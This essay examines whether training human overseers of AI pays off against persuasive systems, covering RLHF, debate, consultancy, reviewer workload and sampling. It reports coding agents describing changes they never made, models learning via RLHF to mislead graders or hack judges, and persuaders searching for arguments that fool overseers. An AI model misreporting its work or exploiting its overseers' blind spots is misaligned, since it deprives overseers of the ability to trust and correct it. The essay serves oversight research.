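# Is it worth training human overseers as AI grows more persuasive?

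## What human overseers do and what training them means

Human overseers check what an AI system produces or proposes to do before anyone relies on it. An overseer might be a contractor who grades chatbot answers or an office worker who approves a program's request to send a file. Overseers often base their judgments on what the system writes about its own work, so a system that writes convincingly can mislead them. Researchers disagree about whether training overseers is a good way to address this problem.

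Suppose a programmer is reviewing the work of a coding agent, an AI system that edits software on its own. The agent has submitted a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes with a written description. According to the description, the agent fixed a flaw in the login code and wrote new tests to confirm the fix. The agent did fix the flaw, but it wrote no tests. The description is fluent and mostly true, and the reviewer has to approve or reject the request while eleven more are waiting.

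Cases like this turn up in real projects. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. Its scoring rule flagged 406 (1.7%) because the description matched the code badly. Among 432 mismatched requests sorted by hand, the most common fault, at 45%, was a description of changes the agent had never made. Projects accepted 28% of the flagged requests, compared with 80% of the others. These rates don't show how many reviewers believed the false descriptions, since a reviewer can knowingly merge good code with a bad description.

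### Where human verdicts enter

The reviewer's click decides one change to one program. A grader's click reaches further, because developers train models on it. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of its statistics, lays out the steps. The developer first trains a model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Graders then compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt and pick the better ones, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the usual form, the predicted chance that a grader prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

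$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

A person is equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, but is almost certain to prefer the higher-scoring one when the gap is wide. In the last step, the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly.

An answer's truth affects this procedure only through the grader's opinion of it. Suppose a grader likes an answer partly for how correct it is and partly for how convincing it sounds. The reward model learns the sum of the two, and training then increases whichever is easier to increase. On hard questions, where the grader can barely check correctness, that may well be how convincing the answer sounds. This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone, because training reinforces whatever graders prefer when they compare answers.

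Graders' random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the errors they share do not. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists several shared errors: irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences, an early number pulls later estimates toward it, and people stop searching once an answer seems good enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when a model is trained on human judgments of tasks that people judge badly, its remaining errors will resemble the ones people fail to spot. In judge hacking, a model learns to exploit its grader's errors instead of giving better answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) traces this to the same cause, an imperfect reward.

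Human overseers also audit AI activity. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), predicts that automated filters will make the first pass over a powerful system's activity and that people will confirm any costly response to an alarm. It can be hard to stay attentive when nearly everything under review is harmless, and the auditor may never have seen the code before.

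Overseers also approve actions while an agent works. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues what they are shown, which can be a whole plan, a line-by-line list of changes to a file, or a request for wider permissions. Checking only the finished code would miss some harms, because an agent can delete files or leak data along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends treating action approval and code review as separate checks, and found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and start to approve without looking. Anthropic and Perplexity, which sell such agents, call this a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

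An overseer who approves an AI agent's plans can also be grading them for training without knowing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a tired overseer accepts a plan because its rationale reads well, the developer counts the approval as a success, and later training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those summaries and plans then make the next overseer less careful. The paper presents this as a risk that follows from how developers measure success, and does not show it happening in a deployed product.

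### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Here, a persuader is an AI system or a person trying to move someone to a given conclusion, true or false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and notes that AI models can already outdo people who have a financial incentive to persuade. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

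*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a different test to distinguish persuasion from deception. A system is deceiving rather than persuading if it promotes a claim but does not act as though the claim were true. The advantage of this test is that a researcher can run it from outside, by changing the inputs and watching whether the behaviour changes, without settling whether a machine has beliefs.

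The difference matters for a model that RLHF has shaped to sound right. Such a model may behave in every respect as though its wrong answer were correct. It deceives nobody by the second test, and the word "deliberately" makes it hard to classify under the first, but the overseer still approves a wrong answer. A method that looks for a gap between what a model represents as true and what it writes could catch only models that are deceptive by the second test, so it would not flag this one.

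Rational persuasion also means that an overseer should not aim to be immovable. Someone who resists every argument will resist the good ones too.

### How debate and consultancy run

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more or work faster than they do. Most try to break a hard judgment into easier ones that a person can get right. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, does this by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge.

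Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The experimenters write two statements on a technical subject, one true and one false. A non-expert judge picks the one that seems right and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the same AI model then each defend one statement over three rounds. In each round, both write at most 100 words at the same time and see only what the other wrote in earlier rounds, because judges can favor whoever speaks second when debaters take turns. After the third round, the judge reads the transcript, chooses again and gives a new confidence rating. The experimenters also prepare each debate with the order of the two sides swapped, in case position on the page sways judges.

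Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains. If so, a debater's best strategy is to argue honestly, because the opponent will expose any dishonest argument. The assumption fails when a false argument is simple to state but takes pages to refute.

In consultancy, a single AI system defends whichever of the two answers it is assigned, with no opponent. The judge questions it for the same number of rounds as in debate and then decides. Over many sessions, the system defends the true answer half the time. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, and Carro and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for RLHF, where the grader also has no opposing expert to point out faults.

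The even split makes consultancy an artificial test, because a judge who always agrees with the system scores 50%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant, open consultancy, in which the system argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway. A judge who always agrees then scores the same as the system. If the system is right nine times in ten, the judge can improve on that only by catching some of the wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. This is closer to the position of the reviewer with the pull request, who has good reason to think the agent is usually right.

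### What counts as training

"Training" can mean at least five things. Forewarning, which takes the least effort, means telling people before an exchange that the other side may try to persuade or mislead them. The reviewer might see a note at the top of the screen that agents sometimes describe tests they never wrote. Inoculation exposes people to weakened forms of a misleading argument so that they resist the full form later. The reviewer would see a few clumsily padded descriptions, with an explanation of how each one misleads.

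Critical-thinking routines are fixed habits for reaching a verdict. Gong and colleagues suggest some for this job, such as checking that the request changes any code at all and asking whether the description is too short for the amount of code. Mitchell and colleagues collect more general ones, such as writing down a verdict before seeing the AI system's recommendation, or stopping at a high-stakes moment to ask what evidence would change the verdict.

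In practice with feedback, the overseer judges a series of cases whose answers the trainer already knows, and learns after each one whether the verdict was right. Everyday oversight seldom provides this feedback, because nobody tells reviewers which faults they missed. An organisation can provide some by planting known errors and checking who catches them. Subject expertise takes longest to develop. A reviewer who knows the login code well can see what is missing without relying on the description. Mitchell and her co-authors want overseers to keep doing the underlying task themselves, without AI, so that they don't lose this knowledge.

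Any of these can make people more doubtful without making them better judges. Training should aim for discernment, the ability to accept true claims and reject false ones. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and accepts 76 of the true ones and 14 of the false ones. After a warning, the reviewer accepts 60 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. The reviewer now rejects four more false claims but also sixteen more true ones, so the number of correct verdicts drops from 82 to 70, although a study that counted only the false claims would show an improvement.

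It also matters whether the overseer has help. Unaided judgment is a verdict that a person reaches without advice from any AI system on the matter. The justification written by the system under review does not count as advice, because it is part of what the overseer is judging. Ordinary tools, such as test suites, do not count either. A judge in a consultancy therefore works unaided, while a judge in a debate has help from the debater who attacks the false answer.

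In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) built a clear example of aided judgment. A second AI model reads along while a person talks with a possibly manipulative one, and sends the person private warnings. It cannot block anything, and the person still makes the decision. Training could target either aided or unaided judgment, but the skills differ. An unaided overseer has to find the fault, while an aided one has to know when to believe the helper.

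### The question as an investment

An organisation could use the time it spends training overseers for something else. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on what it achieves, how long the gain lasts, and what the alternatives would have achieved.

Suppose a reviewer sees one bad proposal a week, and a day of training raises the share of bad proposals they catch from 60% to 70%. The training yields one extra catch if the effect fades after ten weeks, and about five if it lasts a year. Whether one catch is worth a day depends on the harm the bad proposal would have done, and it may be worth it when the agent has access to a hospital's records. The calculation is different for graders, because their verdicts shape a model that many other people will use. The gain may also end when a reviewer who has learned one model's habits is given a new model to supervise, even if the reviewer remembers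 the training.

Most alternatives to spending effort on training overseers are technical. An AI checker examines another AI system's output and reports faults to a person or a training process. It can read every pull request, though it may share blind spots with the system that wrote them. Interpretability studies a model's internal workings to learn what it represents or intends. AI control uses safeguards designed to limit harm even if an AI system is working against its overseers.

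Some researchers would train people to judge better, because human judgments feed every stage of training and supervision. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues stress this in *AI alignment is a human problem*, and Irving and Amanda Askell made the same case in 2019. Others would put the effort into AI checkers, interpretability and control, because they think selecting and training judges will probably not be enough when human judgment itself is the limit. Bowkis and colleagues hold this view about the hardest research judgments. Still others would train people and AI detectors together, hoping for what *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls complementarity, the gain available when people and AI systems make different mistakes and someone can combine their verdicts.

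## The case for training people

Researchers began arguing for work on human judges before AI systems could debate in ordinary language. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, made the case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They announced at the time that OpenAI was hiring social scientists to run the experiments.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" starts from a common plan for teaching AI systems what people want, which is to ask people a very large number of questions. If people answered reliably, the only remaining doubts would concern the machine learning. But people have biases and gaps in their knowledge, so somebody has to find out where their answers go wrong, and most machine learning researchers lack the background to do it.

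Debate was their main example. In one illustration, two AI systems advise a person on whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali. One objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once it is raised. Debate can therefore help a good judge reach answers they couldn't reach alone. If a judge readily accepts bad evidence for what they already believe, debate makes their answers worse, because the debaters learn to supply that evidence.

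Irving and Askell expected honesty to win debates when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and deception to win when it is below. Debate would then amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. They called the threshold an intuition, and warned that it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. Nobody can work out from the rules of debate whether people are above the threshold, so they wanted experiments on people.

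AI systems of the time argued too poorly for this, so people would play both debaters and the judge. Such experiments are harder to design than they look. In one prototype, the two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One debater lies, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent lies quickly. An AI system may not have this difficulty, so learning the trick might not make a judge any better at overseeing one.

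Irving and Askell thought researchers might "find, train, or assemble" gifted judges of debates, a hope they drew from forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept their lead for years. They improved with practice and did better still in teams. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still improved accuracy a year or two later. But forecasters, unlike overseers, eventually find out whether they were right, and the events they predict don't adapt to their weaknesses, as an AI system trained to win debates would.

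### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

*AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Irving and colleagues, extends the argument beyond debate to alignment in general, meaning the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want. An AI agent can solve expert-level problems and still fail in ways nobody expects. It also isn't restrained by the norms and institutions that make it fairly safe to delegate work to another person. Supervision has to make up for that, and the paper identifies five bottlenecks that limit how well people can supervise. The examples in the table draw on a companion workshop paper by Voudouris and colleagues, AISI's research agenda and, for values, Irving and Askell.

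| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A grader who prefers answer A to answer B switches to B when an irrelevant third answer appears beside them |
| Plural and contested values | In a game where one player invests money with another, the fair share to return differs between communities |
| Limited attention and throughput | An auditor watches a long stream of harmless activity and misses the rare exception |
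| Limited counterfactual reasoning | An overseer has to approve or reject a plan without being able to foresee all its consequences |
| Expertise-limited verification | A grader reads a program and can't tell whether it will run |

The paper describes the central challenge as amplifying human supervision so that it stays reliable when AI systems produce more than people can watch and when the problems are too hard for people to solve unaided.

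### Why the human part might deserve the effort

One argument for training people is that human verdicts enter at every stage, from selecting a model's training data to supervising its work, so bad judgment can do damage throughout. Building AI checkers doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to decide whether a checker's reports are right before relying on it. Irving and Askell added that knowledge about judges should outlast any particular method: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This argument explains why human error matters, but it doesn't establish whether an organisation can reduce the error or what that would cost.

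Sam Bowman gave a different argument in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a 2023 talk about his work at New York University and Anthropic. He wanted a way to trust AI answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. An overseer can't assume that an AI system argues for what it believes, so the system's assurance that an answer is correct isn't enough. Bowman compared this to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

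Bowman treated human supervision as the source of trust, so any reliance on an answer should trace back to a case in which a person fully understood why the answer was right. Two AI debaters give a human judge arguments and evidence to check, such as scientific papers or code to run, but the judge isn't supposed to defer to either debater. If one debater argues much better but doesn't make a complete case, the judge should still give each side a 50% chance of being right.

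Bowman's plan trains its judges through practice with feedback. In a trial with human debaters, mostly from a university debate team, judges reached about 84% accuracy after months of work. They still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman found the result both reassuring and worrying, because after so much effort there were no easy improvements left to make.

One person in Bowman's audience asked what happens when both debaters share a mistaken theory and neither notices. Bowman replied that the judge has to verify the sources and the logic personally, so a successful debate would often come close to a proof and would be expensive to run. Another person suggested that debaters trained to win would learn to hide their errors in people's blind spots. Bowman answered that he had in mind "a very small, very heavily trained group of judges", and that a careful judge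 who kept being fooled by the same fallacy would probably learn to spot it. He conceded that the method fails if some weaknesses survive any amount of training.

People provide independent grounds for trust only to the extent that they check something the model didn't write. An overseer who approves a plan after reading the model's own summary is mostly passing on the model's claims. Training could teach overseers to check the evidence themselves, but that may not be enough. When Recchia and colleagues had people research an AI system's answers online, participants grew more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

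### Using knowledge of human error in AI-aided methods

Studies of human error would also help people who would rather work on AI systems. In *Human-AI complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues discuss two ways of using AI in grading: an AI system can assist the grader, or people and AI systems can grade separately while a rule picks whose verdict to use on each item. Both designs depend on knowing when a person is the more reliable judge, and the first also has to keep graders from relying too much on the AI. *Can we trust the judge?* likewise proposes using techniques from cognitive science in tests of debate.

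A post by AISI researchers, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, works out where a measurement of human error would enter a debate method. It treats the human judge as a function H that answers simple questions x, and larger arguments rest on those answers. The judge may be wrong on at most a small share ε of questions:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

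Here μ describes how often each question comes up. Nobody knows which of the judge's answers are the wrong ones.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. The post adds a rule that lets Bob overrule the human judge's answers on any set of questions he chooses, as long as the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of the total. The judge's real errors could be any such set, so Alice has to win against the worst one. She loses if her case depends on a single answer, because Bob can overrule it, but he may not be able to overrule enough answers if her case has many separate supports. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement still holds no matter which ε share of the answers is wrong.

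Training judges would help here by lowering ε. Bob could then overrule fewer answers, and Alice could establish true statements that have fewer supports.

A judge who is right on 99% of everyday questions might still be wrong on most of the questions in a debate. Skilled debaters may steer toward strange questions that people seldom meet, and those could fall almost entirely within the small share that people get wrong. Tests and training therefore need to use the questions an AI debater would put to the judge, because an everyday sample could overstate the judge's accuracy.

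A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Someone replied with two options: checking judges against expert teams with more time, or raising ε until the method stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. They acknowledged that the second option sets ε by what keeps the method competitive, not by what is safe.

### What AISI wants tested

Supporters also argue that the field has barely tried to train overseers. Voudouris and colleagues call the cognitive and social side of human supervision "strikingly under-examined", and Recchia and colleagues found little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight, although psychologists have studied the same biases for decades in other settings. This neglect suggests that easy discoveries may remain, but it isn't evidence that they do. The argument also applies equally to every way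 of improving human judgment.

AISI's cognitive science agenda lists experiments on this gap. It assumes a model that knows more about the task than its graders do. The open question is how the graders' verdicts could still train the model to give good answers.

Several of the experiments concern how to combine verdicts. A developer could give less weight to choices that a grader feels unsure about, or to graders whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Suppose one grader is 90% sure that an answer is correct, while two others are each 60% sure that it is wrong. A majority vote rejects the answer. If the graders judge independently, their confidence matches how often they are right, and the answer was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, the odds that it is correct are

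$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

or four to one in favour, which is an 80% chance. The gain disappears if a fluent wrong answer has made the first grader overconfident, so the agenda's question is whether weighting helps with real graders and real models.

AISI also wants to know whether graders do better after discussing their preferences with one another. Time to reflect might help too, but slower grading produces less training data. Ideally, graders would decide quickly on very easy items and on very hard ones, where more thought won't help. AISI asks whether people can learn to divide their time this way, which is one of the few questions in its agenda about what an individual grader could learn.

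Other experiments could let graders question the model, to find out which questions help expose a wrong answer and whether people tend to ask them. Earlier debate studies with human participants found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language. One proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved earlier copy of its opponent, which can't adjust its meaning to suit the later argument. AISI wants researchers to test whether the benefit holds up in new human experiments, though these can only imitate the method because nobody can save a copy of a person.

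For auditors, the agenda proposes finding ways to sustain attention and running trials in which people look for real security flaws in unfamiliar code or for suspicious activity by an AI agent.

### Training, selecting judges or changing the procedure

An organisation could accept all these arguments and still decide not to train its overseers. It could instead choose better judges, or change how ordinary judges reach a verdict.

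Irving and Askell left the choice open. They put seven questions to social scientists. One is whether training improves judges, and another is whether researchers can tell good judges from bad. Three are about procedure: which questions to ask people, what debaters may say, and how judges should work together. The other two are how well untrained people judge and whether skill in one subject carries over to another.

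The organisers' own informal trials suggest that changing the debate procedure can help judges. In a debate between computer scientists, a layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. For the next debate, on a different question, the organisers trained nobody but let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. The organisers warned against treating the debates as data.

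Most of the later work also leans toward methods other than training. AISI describes its problem as mechanism design, which means choosing rules that get good results from fallible people. Giving less weight to poorly calibrated graders is a mild form of selection. The post on human error treats judge training as one of several design elements, and its new idea is a rule for Bob. Voudouris and colleagues write of amplifying human supervision, which better procedures could do without making any grader more skilled.

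Advice on workplace oversight strikes a similar balance between training and other measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that overseers judge before they see the AI system's recommendation. It adds that they should give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, have a manageable workload, and practice on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

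Irving now talks mostly about designing the contest. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June, he compared a misaligned AI system to Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader called votes when enough opponents had left the chamber. Irving's remedy was an equally skilled rival who would point out the trick so that everyone else could change the rule.

Bowman gives the clearest support for training individuals, but even his plan combines it with debate and a small panel. Training also helps with some of the five bottlenecks more than others. Practice with feedback might reduce some biases. Training can't settle a disagreement about values, and trying to would replace the graders' values with the trainer's. Shorter shifts would probably help tired auditors more than another course. Teaching graders the subject helps them check code until the model knows more than any available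 teacher.

Selecting good judges would be easy if there were a reliable test of judging ability. Irving and Askell doubted that testing subject knowledge would work, because expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Any test also needs to be checked for bias, since it determines whose judgments shape the model.

Procedures have also done poorly in the few simple cases that Recchia and colleagues tested. In their preliminary experiment with 192 people, an AI model alone answered 75% of hard two-choice questions correctly. People who talked with the model before answering got 69%. Those who also read a short AI-written argument for each side got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the main study, AI-written research questions for checking the model's answers gave no overall advantage. The researchers note that more elaborate procedures, such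 as debate over several rounds, might do better.

Some procedures, such as majority voting, also depend on the skill that training is meant to provide. Irving and Askell point out that majority voting strengthens judgments that are slightly better than chance and worsens those that are slightly below it. If eleven independent graders are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If a persuasive false argument lowers each grader to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding graders lowers that further. A developer facing a skilled persuader therefore has to find or train graders who stay above 50% on the disputed question before pooling their judgments can help.

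The hours of training required depend heavily on how many people have to be trained. Irving and Askell thought that training a very capable system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people. Giving 10,000 graders a hundred hours of instruction each would take a million hours, while the same course for a panel of twenty would take 2,000. Bowman's small panel is therefore much easier to justify. He suggested that a model imitating the judge could handle other cases, though that model could also pick up any blind spots the panel still had. The panel would also have to learn on questions with known answers and then judge questions whose answers are unknown, and Bowman called it a big open question whether the skill carries over.

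## The case for putting the effort elsewhere

Sceptics think that training overseers may help, but that people can't improve as fast as AI systems do, so most of the money and research time should go to other work. Nobody prominent in AI safety seems to think that organisations should stop training overseers altogether.

Bowkis and colleagues come closest to dismissing the training of human overseers. Their paper examines plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents, including the research used to decide whether the next model is safe to release. They consider improving human judgment directly, by choosing and training judges, giving them better review tools or organising how they deliberate, but write that these measures are "likely to be insufficient, as human judgement is fundamentally limited". Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, had hoped in 2019 to find and train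 gifted judges of debates. These views are compatible, because a measure can be insufficient and still be worth taking. Even the scalable oversight methods they turn to instead would leave some judgments to people.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gives a reason to put the effort elsewhere. He expects checking a model's behaviour to get harder as models improve, because more capable models are better at acting well during tests. He sees no fundamental reason why examining a model's internal workings must also get harder. His list of priorities includes interpretability, AI control, oversight methods that work when no person knows the right answer, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. It doesn't include training human reviewers. But Hubinger also thought people could still understand what the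 models of late 2025 were doing by reviewing their work directly, so his worry was mostly about later systems.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", a line that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an example in the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. An AI system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, and a human grader asked whether the code contains a back door "simply wouldn't know". Training could make the grader more careful, but the grader still couldn't answer without being able to read the language.

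Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, told reporters he now expects training on human feedback to "probably break down at some point" (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, 2026). He thinks people will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems, and that this will bring its own risks.

### Models change within months

An organisation could accept that human review will one day fail and still train its reviewers for the years before then, but that plan looks worse if only months remain. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, Christiano called the previous three to six months of AI progress "extremely alarming" (80,000 Hours, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). The next evening he cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably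 a year earlier and now do about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). 80,000 Hours also reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found the company's AI improving twice as fast as last year.

People don't get better at reviewing code nearly this fast, and working with AI may make them worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those given AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those without it.

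How long training stays useful depends on what the overseer learned. Learning that one model pads its descriptions stops helping when the next model writes concisely. Knowing the login code helps until the model writes changes that the reviewer can't follow. The reviewer's job may also disappear before the training goes out of date. Bodkin and colleagues quote a scale of AI adoption from Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He places Anthropic at the step where automated reviews do the routine checking and people step in only for exceptions. A course on judging individual pull requests would be of little use to people who no longer do that work.

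Researchers also need time to find out which training works. By the time they have recruited participants, run the sessions and analysed the results, the AI persuader in the experiment may be two versions out of date. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith similarly worries that safety work will fall behind if it stays "bottlenecked on slow, scarce humans" while AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems. He wants AI to do much more of the safety research. He is writing about researchers rather than overseers, but training programmes need the same scarce people to design and attend them.

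Irving and Askell's remark that algorithms change and humans don't is a partial answer to the argument that lessons have a short lifetime. If people keep the same biases, a lesson about those biases stays true whichever model they supervise. Opening the test file before believing that the tests exist is a useful habit whoever wrote the description. The argument is strong against lessons about one model's quirks but weaker against general habits of checking. It is also weaker where an organisation keeps running an older, cheaper model that its reviewers already know.

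### More work than people can read

Bodkin and colleagues note that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies. Anthropic predicts that human review will hold up AI development if people can't review code as fast as its models write it. Some people have already stopped trying, such as Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while the number of human review comments per line had fallen.

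*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when reviewers come to trust the output, stop forming their own view of the task, and develop approval fatigue. This can go on for a long time before a visible failure, so an organisation may not know that its oversight has stopped working.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns the volume problem into a simple model. If V items arrive in a given period and each takes L hours to review properly, the reviewers can keep up only while V × L is no larger than C, the hours they have. Suppose the workload V × L grows by a fraction g each year, while capacity stays fixed. Multiplying capacity by κ, through hiring, training or better tools, then delays the moment of overload by

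$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years.}$$

Extra review capacity is a poor defence against a workload that grows exponentially, because the time gained rises only with the logarithm of capacity. When the workload grows 30% a year, doubling capacity gains 2.6 years. A course that makes reviewers 20% faster without any loss of care would gain about eight months, or about three months if the workload doubles every year.

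Training overseers to resist persuasion may slow them down. A reviewer who learns to open every file and check every claim needs more hours per item, which raises L. If each review takes 25% longer, the team can handle a fifth fewer items, and at 30% growth it becomes overloaded about ten months sooner.

Naito's model is theoretical, and he applies it to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patent applications and academic papers. In a hospital where doctors review AI diagnoses, the number of patients doesn't grow just because the AI can write more, so training might keep up there. A company that runs its own coding agents could also keep the workload down by running fewer of them, but its work would slow down, and the AI companies' reports suggest that they have chosen speed.

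The argument isn't necessarily a reason to use AI checkers either. Naito objects that somebody accountable must still verify the checker, and proposes limiting how much work enters review instead. A limit slows the growth of the workload, which delays overload much more than a one-off rise in capacity. In his simulations, his scheme for limiting work delayed overload by a median of three years more than enlarging review capacity alone.

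Another way to cope is to put the effort into understanding only a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody on the team can, the work stops until somebody can. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more carefully, citing an experiment in which people who felt accountable relied less on automation.

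Sampling finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. If 1% of 10,000 changes are bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. If only one of the 10,000 is bad, the chance is 1%. The reviewer then has to recognise the bad change. When an organisation can read only one item in a hundred, each reviewing mistake matters more, which is a reason to train the few people who review.

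### A persuader needs only one argument that works

An overseer's average error rate can also make oversight look more reliable than it is when an AI system is being trained against that overseer. Such training leaves behind the errors that reviewers tend to miss, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that more of it could make those errors even harder to spot. Punishing the errors that people do catch carries a similar risk, because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of Christiano's account.

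A short calculation shows how search weakens the benefit of training. Let p be the probability that one false argument fools the judge. If the persuader makes n independent tries, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Now suppose that training halves p from 10% to 5%, which would be a large improvement.

| Tries | Chance of fooling the untrained judge | Chance of fooling the trained judge |
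|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.4% |

Training halves the chance that a single try succeeds, from 10% to 5%, but the persuader is still almost certain to succeed at least once in a hundred tries. To keep that risk at 10%, training would have to cut the chance per try to about 0.1%. Training does double the average number of tries the persuader needs, from ten to twenty, which helps a lot if each try is slow or risky for the persuader, but very little if it can try again quickly and safely.

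The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, that the tries are independent, and that one success is enough to do the harm. In practice, p may fall if a judge catches one lie and becomes suspicious, or rise if the persuader learns from each rejection.

Whether the persuader's attempts are independent matters most. A reviewer might believe almost anything about encryption but never be fooled about databases. A persuader that fails once with a claim about databases will then keep failing, however many versions it writes. If the reviewer's weaknesses depend entirely on the subject, the risk stays at p after any number of tries. In most real cases, the risk probably lies between p and the figures in the table.

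An organisation can also limit the tries. With a cap of two, the risk is 19% for the untrained judge and just under 10% for the trained one, so training is still worth nearly its full value. Consequences work as well as caps. Suppose the organisation shuts an agent down once it recognises an attempt to deceive, and that it recognises a fraction c of the failed attempts. If the agent otherwise keeps trying, its chance of ever succeeding is

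$$\frac{p}{p+c(1-p)}$$

When c is one half, this comes to 18% before training and 9.5% after. Training and limits therefore work better together, and the search argument counts mainly against training people while letting the agent resubmit without limit.

Attempts that the judge never sees are harder to limit. In RLHF, the reward model scores a great many answers that no person reads, so the search for high-scoring answers may be over before a person reads one. A cap on submissions doesn't limit that search, but a developer can train for fewer steps or stop rewarding human approval on questions that people judge badly.

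Training on familiar tricks may also fail to prepare overseers for errors that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that builds a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal, and puts the word "scheming" in the test's file name. The name can reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer trained on human mistakes might not think to check it.

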